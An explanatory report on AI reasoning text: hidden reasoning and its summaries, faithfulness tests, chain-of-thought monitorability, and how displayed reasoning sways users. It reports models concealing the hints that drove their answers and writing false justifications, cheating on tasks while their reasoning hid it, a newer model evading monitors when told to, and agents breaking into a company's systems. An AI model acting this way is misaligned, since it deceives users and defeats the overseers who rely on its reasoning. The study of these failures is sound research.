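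The companies describe the purpose of the summaries rather differently. In its guide to Gemini, Google calls them "summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts" that offer insight into its reasoning. It recommends them to developers who are unhappy with an answer: "You can see how it broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion." Google gives this advice without a caveat, and it claims too much, because a summary shows at best a summariser's condensed version of how the chain of thought broke down the task. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers a newer service still in testing, likewise tells developers that the service "surfaces this reasoning".

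Anthropic says that the displayed text is "never the raw chain of thought". But it tells developers to read this text if they want "to see the model's reasoning", and says that summarisation "preserves the key ideas". Readers who know that the text is a summary will expect gaps, but may still assume that the rest is accurate and was important to the answer. The nearest thing to a warning about faithfulness is OpenAI's remark about an open research question, which appears in a safety report that few ChatGPT users will see.

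Developers decide how to label the text in their own apps, and many presumably start from the companies' sample code. Anthropic's sample program prints "Thinking:" above text that the guide calls a summary. Most of Google's samples print the accurate label "Thought summary:" or something very similar.

All three companies charge for the text they withhold. In a sample bill from OpenAI, a model produced 1,186 tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so the customer could read only 14% of the output she paid for. The reasoning token count gives her some idea of how much a summary leaves out. A 100-token summary would be about a tenth as long as the original reasoning.

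Sometimes the summary is missing altogether. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several people reported that the summary often came back empty even when they had asked for a detailed one. One of them had wanted to use the summary to find errors in his program.

### What a summary loses

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that hidden reasoning was more detailed than the summaries shown in its place, though they could not guarantee that their copies of the reasoning were exact.

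A summary can be much shorter than the original and still contain what the user needs, but it can also leave that out while being entirely true. Suppose a user asks which of two laptops she should buy for long flights. In its chain of thought, the model compares their prices and weights, notes that there is no battery test for the second laptop, and guesses its battery life from that of an older version. The summary reads, "Comparing the price, weight and battery life of both laptops." The model did compare all three, but the summary doesn't mention that the second laptop's battery life was a guess, and that is the one thing she ought to check before buying.

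The full text might not have helped her. The guess could have been a single line among thousands of words, and she would probably have missed it. A good summary would put it first. Some summaries do include this kind of detail. Willison quotes an early ChatGPT summary that described a mismatch between two crossword answers and a plan to try "CONS" instead of "LIES". A reader would know from this that the first attempt had failed and which squares to check again.

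Calibrated trust therefore depends on how often the summariser keeps the guesses, doubts and shortcuts. The companies could measure this without publishing the hidden text. They could collect chains of thought that contain a guess and report how many of the summaries mention it.

When an app shows no summary, the user has to rely on whatever reasoning the answer itself contains. *Lie to Me* gives some idea of how much the answer leaves out. The researchers gave models hints about the answers to questions, then searched the reasoning and the final answers for mentions of the hints. On average, the hints appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer 28.6% of the time. The figures were 95.5% and 72.5% for DeepSeek-R1, and 93% and 0% for the larger gpt-oss model.

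This is a poor sign for OpenAI's plan to make up for hidden reasoning by having the model repeat useful ideas in its answer, but it doesn't test that plan directly. *Lie to Me* used keyword matching, which can miss a mention or count one wrongly, and gpt-oss is not one of the models whose reasoning OpenAI hides. A hint may also not be the kind of idea OpenAI meant. But a user who got an answer because of a hint in her own question would want to know that, since the answer wouldn't independently confirm what she already thought.

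### The unit-distance proof

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved a famous geometry problem. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. OpenAI (2026) published the proof and what it called "an abridged version of the model’s chain of thought".

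Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, described this document differently. Quanta Magazine asked him whether the model had used anything besides its own chain of thought, such as Lean, a program that checks proofs. He replied that humans don't reason with Lean, and said, "We have released the chain of thought." But according to Quanta, OpenAI had released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced using Codex, another of the company's models. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* also reports that OpenAI did not release the original output.

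The difference between "abridged" and "rewritten" matters. Readers of an abridged text can assume that what remains is in the original words, whereas an editor might have rephrased any sentence in a rewritten one. Bubeck also cited the document when asked how the model had worked, but a rewritten summary is weak evidence of that. If the model had used a proof checker, the editors might have left that out as a technical detail. Nothing indicates that it did use one, but readers have to trust OpenAI on this.

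In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, the mathematicians Alon, Bloom and colleagues verified and simplified the proof, and quoted lines from the chain of thought to suggest where the proof's ideas came from. They found it "unclear" why the model had used one family of number systems when another would have been slightly simpler to write down, but noted a line about possible "nuisances" with the simpler family. That line may well be the explanation. If it comes from the rewritten version, though, a reader can't tell what the original wording was, or whether the editors cut a better reason elsewhere.

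None of this casts doubt on the result, which mathematicians outside OpenAI have checked. The proof had also been edited. Alon and colleagues say in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics in one go and that people then used Codex to improve the presentation. With a similar note about the chain of thought, Quanta's readers would have known what they were being invited to look at.

Even the full chain of thought would have answered only some of the questions about how the model found the proof. According to Smithsonian magazine, Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University who studies AI, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, training data, the prompts people wrote or the computing power it used.

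### Should companies withhold the raw text?

Companies withhold the text for commercial reasons and partly for safety, because competitors can train a model on another model's reasoning, a practice known as distillation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, people who do this without permission often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. The models they train can gain dangerous capabilities without the safeguards Anthropic built to prevent their misuse, for example in cyberattacks. Anthropic adds that the reasoning can contain private information, which encryption hides if someone shares or leaks a transcript.

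A summary of a model's reasoning is much less useful than the full text to someone trying to copy the model, but it also tells honest users less. The company can't easily make an exception for them, because a request from a fake account may look just like theirs. Asking the model to include its reasoning in the answer may not work either, as Anthropic warns that several of its recent models might refuse.

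OpenAI's argument about monitoring is harder to assess. It requires only that the company not train the chain of thought to look good, and a company could avoid such training even if it showed everyone the raw text. But if customers read every line, some will complain about rude, strange or alarming passages, and the company will be tempted to train the model not to produce them. Keeping the text private removes much of that temptation, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company has done such training anyway, or whether its monitoring works.

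Missing reasoning is a bigger problem for people who study these models than for most users. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers wanted to assess legal reasoning, but scored only the final answers because the reasoning summaries were often empty. They considered the summaries "at most a compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" of the reasoning, with "nothing reliable to score". They attributed this to limits on what the company disclosed and did not treat it as evidence that the model had reasoned very little. A court or hospital auditing such a model before using it would face the same obstacle.

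The arguments for withholding the text from the public are much weaker for auditors. An auditor can agree in writing not to train a model on the text, and can report problems to the company privately, which reduces the pressure to make the reasoning presentable. Anthropic's offer in 2025 to discuss full access with some customers suggests that a company can show the text to a few people without making it public. An auditor with that access could compare the summaries with the chains of thought they came from, which users cannot do.

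## Whether written reasoning matches what drives the answer

An auditor who had compared a summary with the full chain of thought would still have to find out whether the chain itself is faithful. Models get more hard questions right when they write out their reasoning, but the text can help produce an answer without correctly reporting what caused it.

### How the text can help and still mislead

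A language model writes one token at a time. To produce each token, it runs a long series of calculations on the question and everything written so far. If it writes that a triangle's third side is 13 cm, every later round of calculations can use the 13. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the written tokens as what carries the process from one round to the next. Very little of what happens within a round appears in the text.

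Researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, who proposed this idea, illustrate it with a thought experiment recounted in TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale*. A person has to solve a problem at a blackboard but loses her memory every ten seconds. Before each loss, she may write one word. After many rounds, the board holds a series of words that helped her reach the solution, but none records what she thought in the ten seconds before she wrote it.

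*State over Tokens* concludes from this thought experiment that researchers should stop interpreting the tokens by their meaning in English, but the thought experiment doesn't quite establish that. Someone with no memory might find plain, accurate notes the most useful, so the words on the board could still be true. Their usefulness doesn't prove that they are true, so researchers test the text by changing something and watching what happens to the answer.

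### The hint test

The best-known test plants a cause and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask them again with a hint that points to a different option, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

If 40 of 100 answers change and the written reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the score is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because nothing indicates that the hint changed the answer.

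The test goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues used a pattern instead of an explicit hint. They showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as option A. In TecnoAndroid's example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might choose Sydney because it is option A, then justify the choice by how well known the city is. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks and that the reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

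In 2025 Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic ran the test on reasoning models, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some of the hints were innocent, such as a user saying she thought the answer was A. Others were statements that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

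In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). *Lie to Me* reports that under 2% of the reasoning chains mentioned using the hint.

A model can copy the answer letter from a hint without reasoning, which *Reasoning for No Reason* counts as a limitation of the experiment. The hint test therefore examines written reasoning that the model may not need to produce its answer.

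### Scores for newer models

*Lie to Me* repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models didn't reliably score higher. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. The increase probably doesn't indicate improvement, because the new hints were blunter, the judging was more lenient, and the company hosting the model may have updated it.

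Measured faithfulness depends heavily on how the reasoning is judged. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used different methods to score the same chains of thought, taken from the 10,276 answers in that experiment that had changed to match a written hint. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Another searched for telltale words, then sent any chain without them to a panel of three other models.

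| What the hint said | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
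| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The word search counted any mention of the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on it. A chain that begins, "The professor favours C, but let me work it out," and then reasons its way to C would pass the word search but may well fail with the stricter judge. The choice of method also changes the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 by one and seventh by the other. Young concludes that scores from studies with different judges can't be meaningfully compared.

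With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, models were most likely to acknowledge the hints that involved breaking rules and least likely to acknowledge the social ones. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which the difference was larger. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is a problem for ordinary users because they rarely give hints that involve breaking rules, but often give social ones by mentioning what they, or someone they trust, believe the answer to be.

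None of the 12 models is one of the hosted models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Outsiders can't run the full test on those as long as the companies withhold the raw text. Anthropic has examined one of its own models, Claude Opus 4.6, with a tool that translates the model's internal numbers into English. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, in 10 of 16 evaluations the translations suggested more than 5% of the time that the model had recognised a test, but in most of them its written reasoning hardly ever mentioned one. The translations are also machine-written explanations, so researchers have to check whether they are faithful.

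*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out another weakness of the hint test, which is that the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Models often answer differently when asked the same question twice. Suppose 3 of the 40 answers in the earlier example would have changed without the hint. The hint didn't influence those 3, so they shouldn't count, and the score should be 10 ÷ 37, or 27%. The correction is small here, but it would be large for a model whose answer changed only six times.

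### Does an omission make the reasoning unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute the conclusions people draw from these scores, arguing that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable account of the model's enormous calculation must leave something out, but the steps it includes may still have influenced the answer.

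The researchers ran other checks on chains of thought that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In another, they retrained the model to unlearn a single step. For one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could check this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. They also found that part of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning, even when the text never mentioned the hint.

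People do something similar. A student who hears that the answer is C may look for arguments for C, find one that convinces her, and write down only that. The argument did help her settle on C, but she wouldn't have looked for it without the tip, and a teacher who knew about the tip would give her argument less weight.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many chains for each question. If the text was merely incomplete, they reasoned, some of the chains should mention the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one chain in 16 mentioned the professor's opinion was close to 90%. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If every chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 of them would be

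1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

and a user normally reads only one chain. The other two models stayed below 50% even with the professor's hint. When the hint was in the question's data or took the form of a visual mark, extra attempts hardly helped.

The objection is still right that the hint test can show that the reasoning left out a cause, but not that the reasons it gave were false. How much the omission matters depends on why someone is reading the reasoning. A mathematician who wants a derivation she can check doesn't need to know what gave the model the idea, but a user who wants an independent check on her own guess needs to know whether the model's answer came from that guess.

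### Changing the steps

Other tests alter the reasoning itself. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues (2023) deleted the end of a chain of thought or inserted a mistake, then had the model continue from the altered text. Accuracy fell sharply on difficult sets of questions, especially if the mistake came early, but hardly changed on easy ones, even when the researchers deleted the entire chain. The models seem to have depended on the written reasoning mainly when the problem was hard for them.

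Even a model that needs to write out its reasoning may not need every step. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of leading open models in which 30 to 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to maths questions. A step can have little impact because it is padding or because the same information appears elsewhere in the text. If a model states twice that a triangle's third side is 13 cm, deleting either statement may not change the answer, even though the model uses the number.

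Sometimes a reader can tell from the written reasoning alone that it is incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model wrongly calculates the longest side as 16 cm, but later uses the correct length, 13 cm, to get a perimeter of 30 cm. It must have obtained the 13 in some way that it didn't write down.

These tests show whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is only part of faithfulness. A chain of thought could pass all of them and still omit the professor's hint.

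### Comparing the stated causes with the real ones

MIT CSAIL's *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they’re lying?* describes a method from MIT and Microsoft that looks for omissions in a model's explanations without planting hints. A second language model lists the main concepts in a question, such as a job candidate's age, gender and skills, then writes realistic versions of the question, each with one concept changed. The researchers note which changes affect the first model's answers and compare these concepts with the ones its explanation implies were important.

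Matton and her colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that some explanations hid the influence of race, income or gender, and that some answers to medical questions left out evidence with a large effect on the recommended treatment. In one case, GPT-3.5 rated female nursing candidates higher than male ones, even when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but its explanations cited only age, skills and traits.

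The result is easier to use than a score. An employer who learns that the explanations omit gender knows not to let the model compare men with women, whereas she would learn very little from a faithfulness score of 0.63. The method can go wrong if the second model makes a mistake or if two concepts are closely linked. For example, if a candidate's years of experience can be guessed from her age, changing only one of them may have little effect on the answer, and the method will underestimate the influence of the one that changed.

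Outsiders could run this method on hosted products because it needs only questions, answers and explanations. This would test the explanation that users see, not the hidden chain of thought, and for many purposes the visible explanation is more relevant. However, the models in the study are old, and its results don't carry over to current ones.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that an unverified chain of thought isn't enough to explain an answer. They set four conditions: the steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The first three correspond to the tests above. The fourth is questionable because a text that accurately reports a model's bad reasoning is still faithful. Barez and colleagues concede this but still count all four as necessary.

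Their practical concern is that other researchers skip the verification. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects what the model computed. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the figures are approximate.

TecnoAndroid reports that an editorial in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence makes a similar argument. According to the editorial, nobody can assume that the intermediate steps match the process behind the conclusion, and a plausible explanation needs to be examined because it does not prove what happened inside the system.

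Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that people shouldn't read a model's written reasoning as thought at all. He told Quanta Magazine that these models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval". In his view, writing words makes the right answer more likely to come next, much as mumbling to yourself can jog your memory, and the content of the words hardly matters. In a 2025 experiment, his group replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University had already found that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning.

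These experiments prove that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, but not that the text is meaningless in the models people use. The mistakes that Lanham and colleagues inserted made answers to hard questions much worse, which should not have happened if the content never mattered. Kambhampati calls his account a working hypothesis. It is a good reason not to assume that the text is a record of thought, but there is too little evidence to treat all of it as meaningless.

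A well-known paper by Apple researchers found that reasoning models collapsed on some puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the paper was wrong because of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, and that discussing what models can do is more productive than explaining their successes away. He may be right about the puzzles, since researchers on both sides acknowledge that negative results from small or old models don't always apply to new ones. But his reply is about whether models can solve problems, and a correct solution doesn't show that the accompanying text explains how the model found it.

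Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks that writing out the reasoning improves results, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer and much of it can be removed. She told the magazine that how much this matters depends on what the system is used for. Biologists rely on AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, without any account of its reasoning. But a system that is right for the wrong reasons may fail on the next problem, and in many fields nobody can check the answer directly.

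### Useful for monitoring

In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argued that a model's written reasoning is imperfect but worth monitoring. They warned that there is "no guarantee that the current degree of visibility will persist", according to NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?*. Their paper, by Korbak and colleagues, describes the ability to monitor this reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety, as Galetti (2026) notes in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*.

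*Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect a property of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. Suppose a programming assistant is asked to fix a faulty program and writes in its chain of thought that it will delete the test that reveals the fault. An observer who reads that line can tell what the assistant plans to do, even if the rest of the text is irrelevant.

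The case for monitoring is strongest when a model can't do a task without writing out intermediate results, because an observer then has a chance of finding them in the text. The experiments in which deleting the text hurt performance only on hard questions fit this argument, and hard tasks are also where a model could do the most damage. However, the strings of dots suggest that even text the model needs may not be readable.

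Monitoring has already been useful in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped investigate the break-in and wrote that the work would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

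*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds of monitorability test developed by researchers at OpenAI. In the first, as in the hint test, researchers change the model's input and see whether a monitor, usually another language model, can work out from the text what changed the behaviour. In the second, the problem has only a few routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify which one the model took. In the third, the monitor looks for a known property of the outcome, such as whether an action was harmful.

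In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released much of this material along with code for the score they use, g-mean². In its basic form, this is

share of true cases that the monitor flags × share of other cases that it clears

A monitor that flags 80% of the true cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

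### What happens when companies train the text

Companies improve reasoning models through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. When OpenAI trained a model in tests not to write about misbehaving, its chain of thought mentioned misbehaviour less, but the model still misbehaved, for example by cheating on a programming task, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Αλυσίδες σκέψεις* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. OpenAI therefore tries not to let the score depend on what the chain of thought contains.

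In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and versions of its Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. The company found no clear decline in how well the models could be monitored through their chains of thought, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

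Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, largely accepted this. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, it judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. This is somewhat reassuring about those models and suggests that a limited amount of accidental grading may do little harm, but it doesn't establish how much grading is safe.

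### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

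Astra also has much more control over its reasoning text than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI instructed the models to alter that text in particular ways, Astra complied 60.9% of the time when its chains ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, while Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Monitoring relies on the text being a by-product of the work. The more freely a model can change the text while still doing the work, the less an observer can infer from the text.

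The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed Astra independently and agreed that it was more opaque. In a summary of the findings quoted by The Stack, the country's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Astra could solve "significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning", and that its raw reasoning was more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. Narayan added that it was too early to call this a trend.

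The first of those findings affects the argument for monitoring. OpenAI suggested that the risk of Astra escaping detection "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks", which fits the view that hard tasks require a model to write out its reasoning. But if each new model can solve harder problems without doing so, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

OpenAI based the findings largely on tests in which it had instructed Astra to avoid detection, so they are not evidence that the model usually conceals what it does. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra violated safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, was nevertheless "deeply worried" and wrote that monitoring the chain of thought has "no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

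The cause is in dispute. The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra partly with a technique that increases the model's ability but hides more of its reasoning. According to Infobae, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused but gave no details. OpenAI said it was confident that changes to the model's architecture were not responsible. Outsiders can't check this, but an unusual design doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* found that DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines many words at once instead of writing them one by one, was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model.

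In some tests, chain-of-thought monitoring was even less effective for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, than for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card, which thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The AI Security Institute also used GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor to find violations that GPT-6 Astra had committed in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a record of the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought, Exame reports. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain why the monitor did worse or give the number of records, so the figures could come from a small sample. A plausible justification in the reasoning may have led the monitor to dismiss violations it would otherwise have flagged, or models from the same family may share blind spots. The institute couldn't easily test which explanation was right, because OpenAI had temporarily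 asked it to process the raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

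## How displayed reasoning affects users' judgement

Reading a chatbot's reasoning may help a person spot a mistake, or it may make a wrong answer more convincing. The effect depends only partly on whether the reasoning matches what the model did, so researchers also have to test readers. They show people right and wrong answers with different kinds of reasoning and record which answers people accept.

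### Answers that people couldn't check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied a difficult case, in which users can follow an explanation but can rarely solve the problem themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and used maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. One problem was to find the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2.

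Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They received $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw different things alongside the answers:

- nothing else
- R1's full chain of thought
- a summary of the chain of thought by another model, GPT-4o mini
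- a one-sided post-hoc explanation by DeepSeek V3, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct
- a two-sided post-hoc explanation by DeepSeek V3, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect

DeepSeek V3 received only the question and the answer, so its explanations could match R1's reasoning only by coincidence. In the one-sided version, it argued for wrong answers as well as right ones.

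| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

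Guessing would give 50% correct judgements, so none of the groups did well. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support "only". People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. The paper describes the chain of thought as persuasive but not informative, yet people who read it accepted right answers about 15 percentage points more often than people who saw no explanation, and accepted wrong ones no more often. The chain-of-thought group also made as many correct judgements as the two-sided group.

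The two-sided group made significantly more correct judgements than the group that saw only answers, and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than the one-sided group. It did not differ significantly from the chain-of-thought or summary groups on either measure, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the study could easily have missed a difference of several points. These results suggest that if a company adds a post-hoc explanation, it should include the case against the answer.

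### What the counterarguments add, and what they cost

Palod and colleagues compare the two-sided explanation to peer review, in which an editor reads about a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding. They did not test why the explanation helped. One likely reason is that an argument for a wrong answer has to gloss over the mistake, which an argument against it may expose. When the answer is right, the objections tend to be weak. R1 solved the integral correctly, and DeepSeek V3 objected that someone might mistake an even function for an odd one or forget a factor of one half, neither of which R1 had done. A reader who can't do the calculus may still notice that these objections describe possible mistakes rather than an actual one.

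The two-sided group accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as the group with no explanation, but more of the answers it accepted were correct. So the list of objections can't have worked just by making people more suspicious of everything. Other measures can have that effect. According to Palod and colleagues, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several ways to discourage overreliance and found that they reduced it without making people's reliance more appropriate.

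A two-sided explanation, which includes counterarguments, takes longer to read, at up to 500 words instead of 250. Users will also reject more right answers than they would with a one-sided explanation, and how much that matters depends on how accurate the model is. In the study, half of the answers were wrong. Per 100 answers, people with the two-sided explanation accepted about 3 fewer right ones and 6 fewer wrong ones than people with the one-sided explanation. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, those with the two-sided explanation would accept 5.7 fewer right answers and only 1.1 fewer wrong ones. The counterarguments would then be worth including only if accepting a wrong answer were more than five times as bad as rejecting a right one. The rates would probably shift as people got used to a better model, but users would still reject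 more right answers in exchange for accepting fewer wrong ones.

Objections may also make people doubt an answer they already know. Participants who said they knew the answer immediately judged correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% with the two-sided one. Among those who thought they could solve the problem given more time, the two-sided explanation raised accuracy from 47.4% to 64.0%. The first comparison is especially uncertain because the researchers chose participants who would seldom know the answer.

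### Explanations that seem to help

After each problem, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the chains of thought. Participants' sense of having understood the model therefore did not indicate where the explanation came from, since the chains of thought were the only texts R1 wrote while working out its answers, and a different model that had never seen R1's reasoning wrote the one-sided explanations.

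How helpful people found a chain of thought was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly, because most of the answers that came with unhelpful chains were wrong. R1 may have written more confused text about problems it couldn't solve. If so, the confusion served as a warning, much like the highlighted commas in Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional classifier, and a summariser that tidies up the text would remove it. People shown summaries made slightly fewer correct judgements than people shown the full text, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

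Users may trust a response with an unfaithful explanation as much as one with a faithful explanation. Palod and colleagues report that Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) found this among people who saw a model's responses in isolation. Chatbot users normally see responses this way, since they get one explanation and have nothing to compare it with.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used moral judgements because people ask chatbots about matters on which they already have a view, as well as about problems with a correct answer, such as exam questions. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for it. Half of the verdicts contradicted the label in the dataset the scenarios came from.

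The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for errors, then added an error to most of it. The error was an omission of an important premise or step, a contradiction of something the text had already stated, or a hallucination, meaning a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

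| Planted error | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People caught about two thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations but well under half of the omissions. Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice an omission they have to work out what is missing. They may also fill in the missing step themselves, or assume the model left it out because it was obvious.

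This weakness is worrying because omissions were also the most common error in unedited reasoning from six models. Using another model to check the reasoning doesn't easily solve the problem. The same six models detected 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. When the researchers told a model to look specifically for omissions, it found 90% of them but also flagged half of the reasoning that had no planted error. Readers of a reasoning summary have an even harder task, because a summary always leaves out steps.

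People's trust correlated more strongly with how much they agreed with the verdict (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with whether they noticed an error (−0.45). The first correlation may be partly inflated by the study's design, because people tend to give similar ratings to consecutive questions on the same scale. It also doesn't show which came first. People may read the reasoning less carefully when they agree with the verdict, or they may change their minds about the verdict after finding a bad argument.

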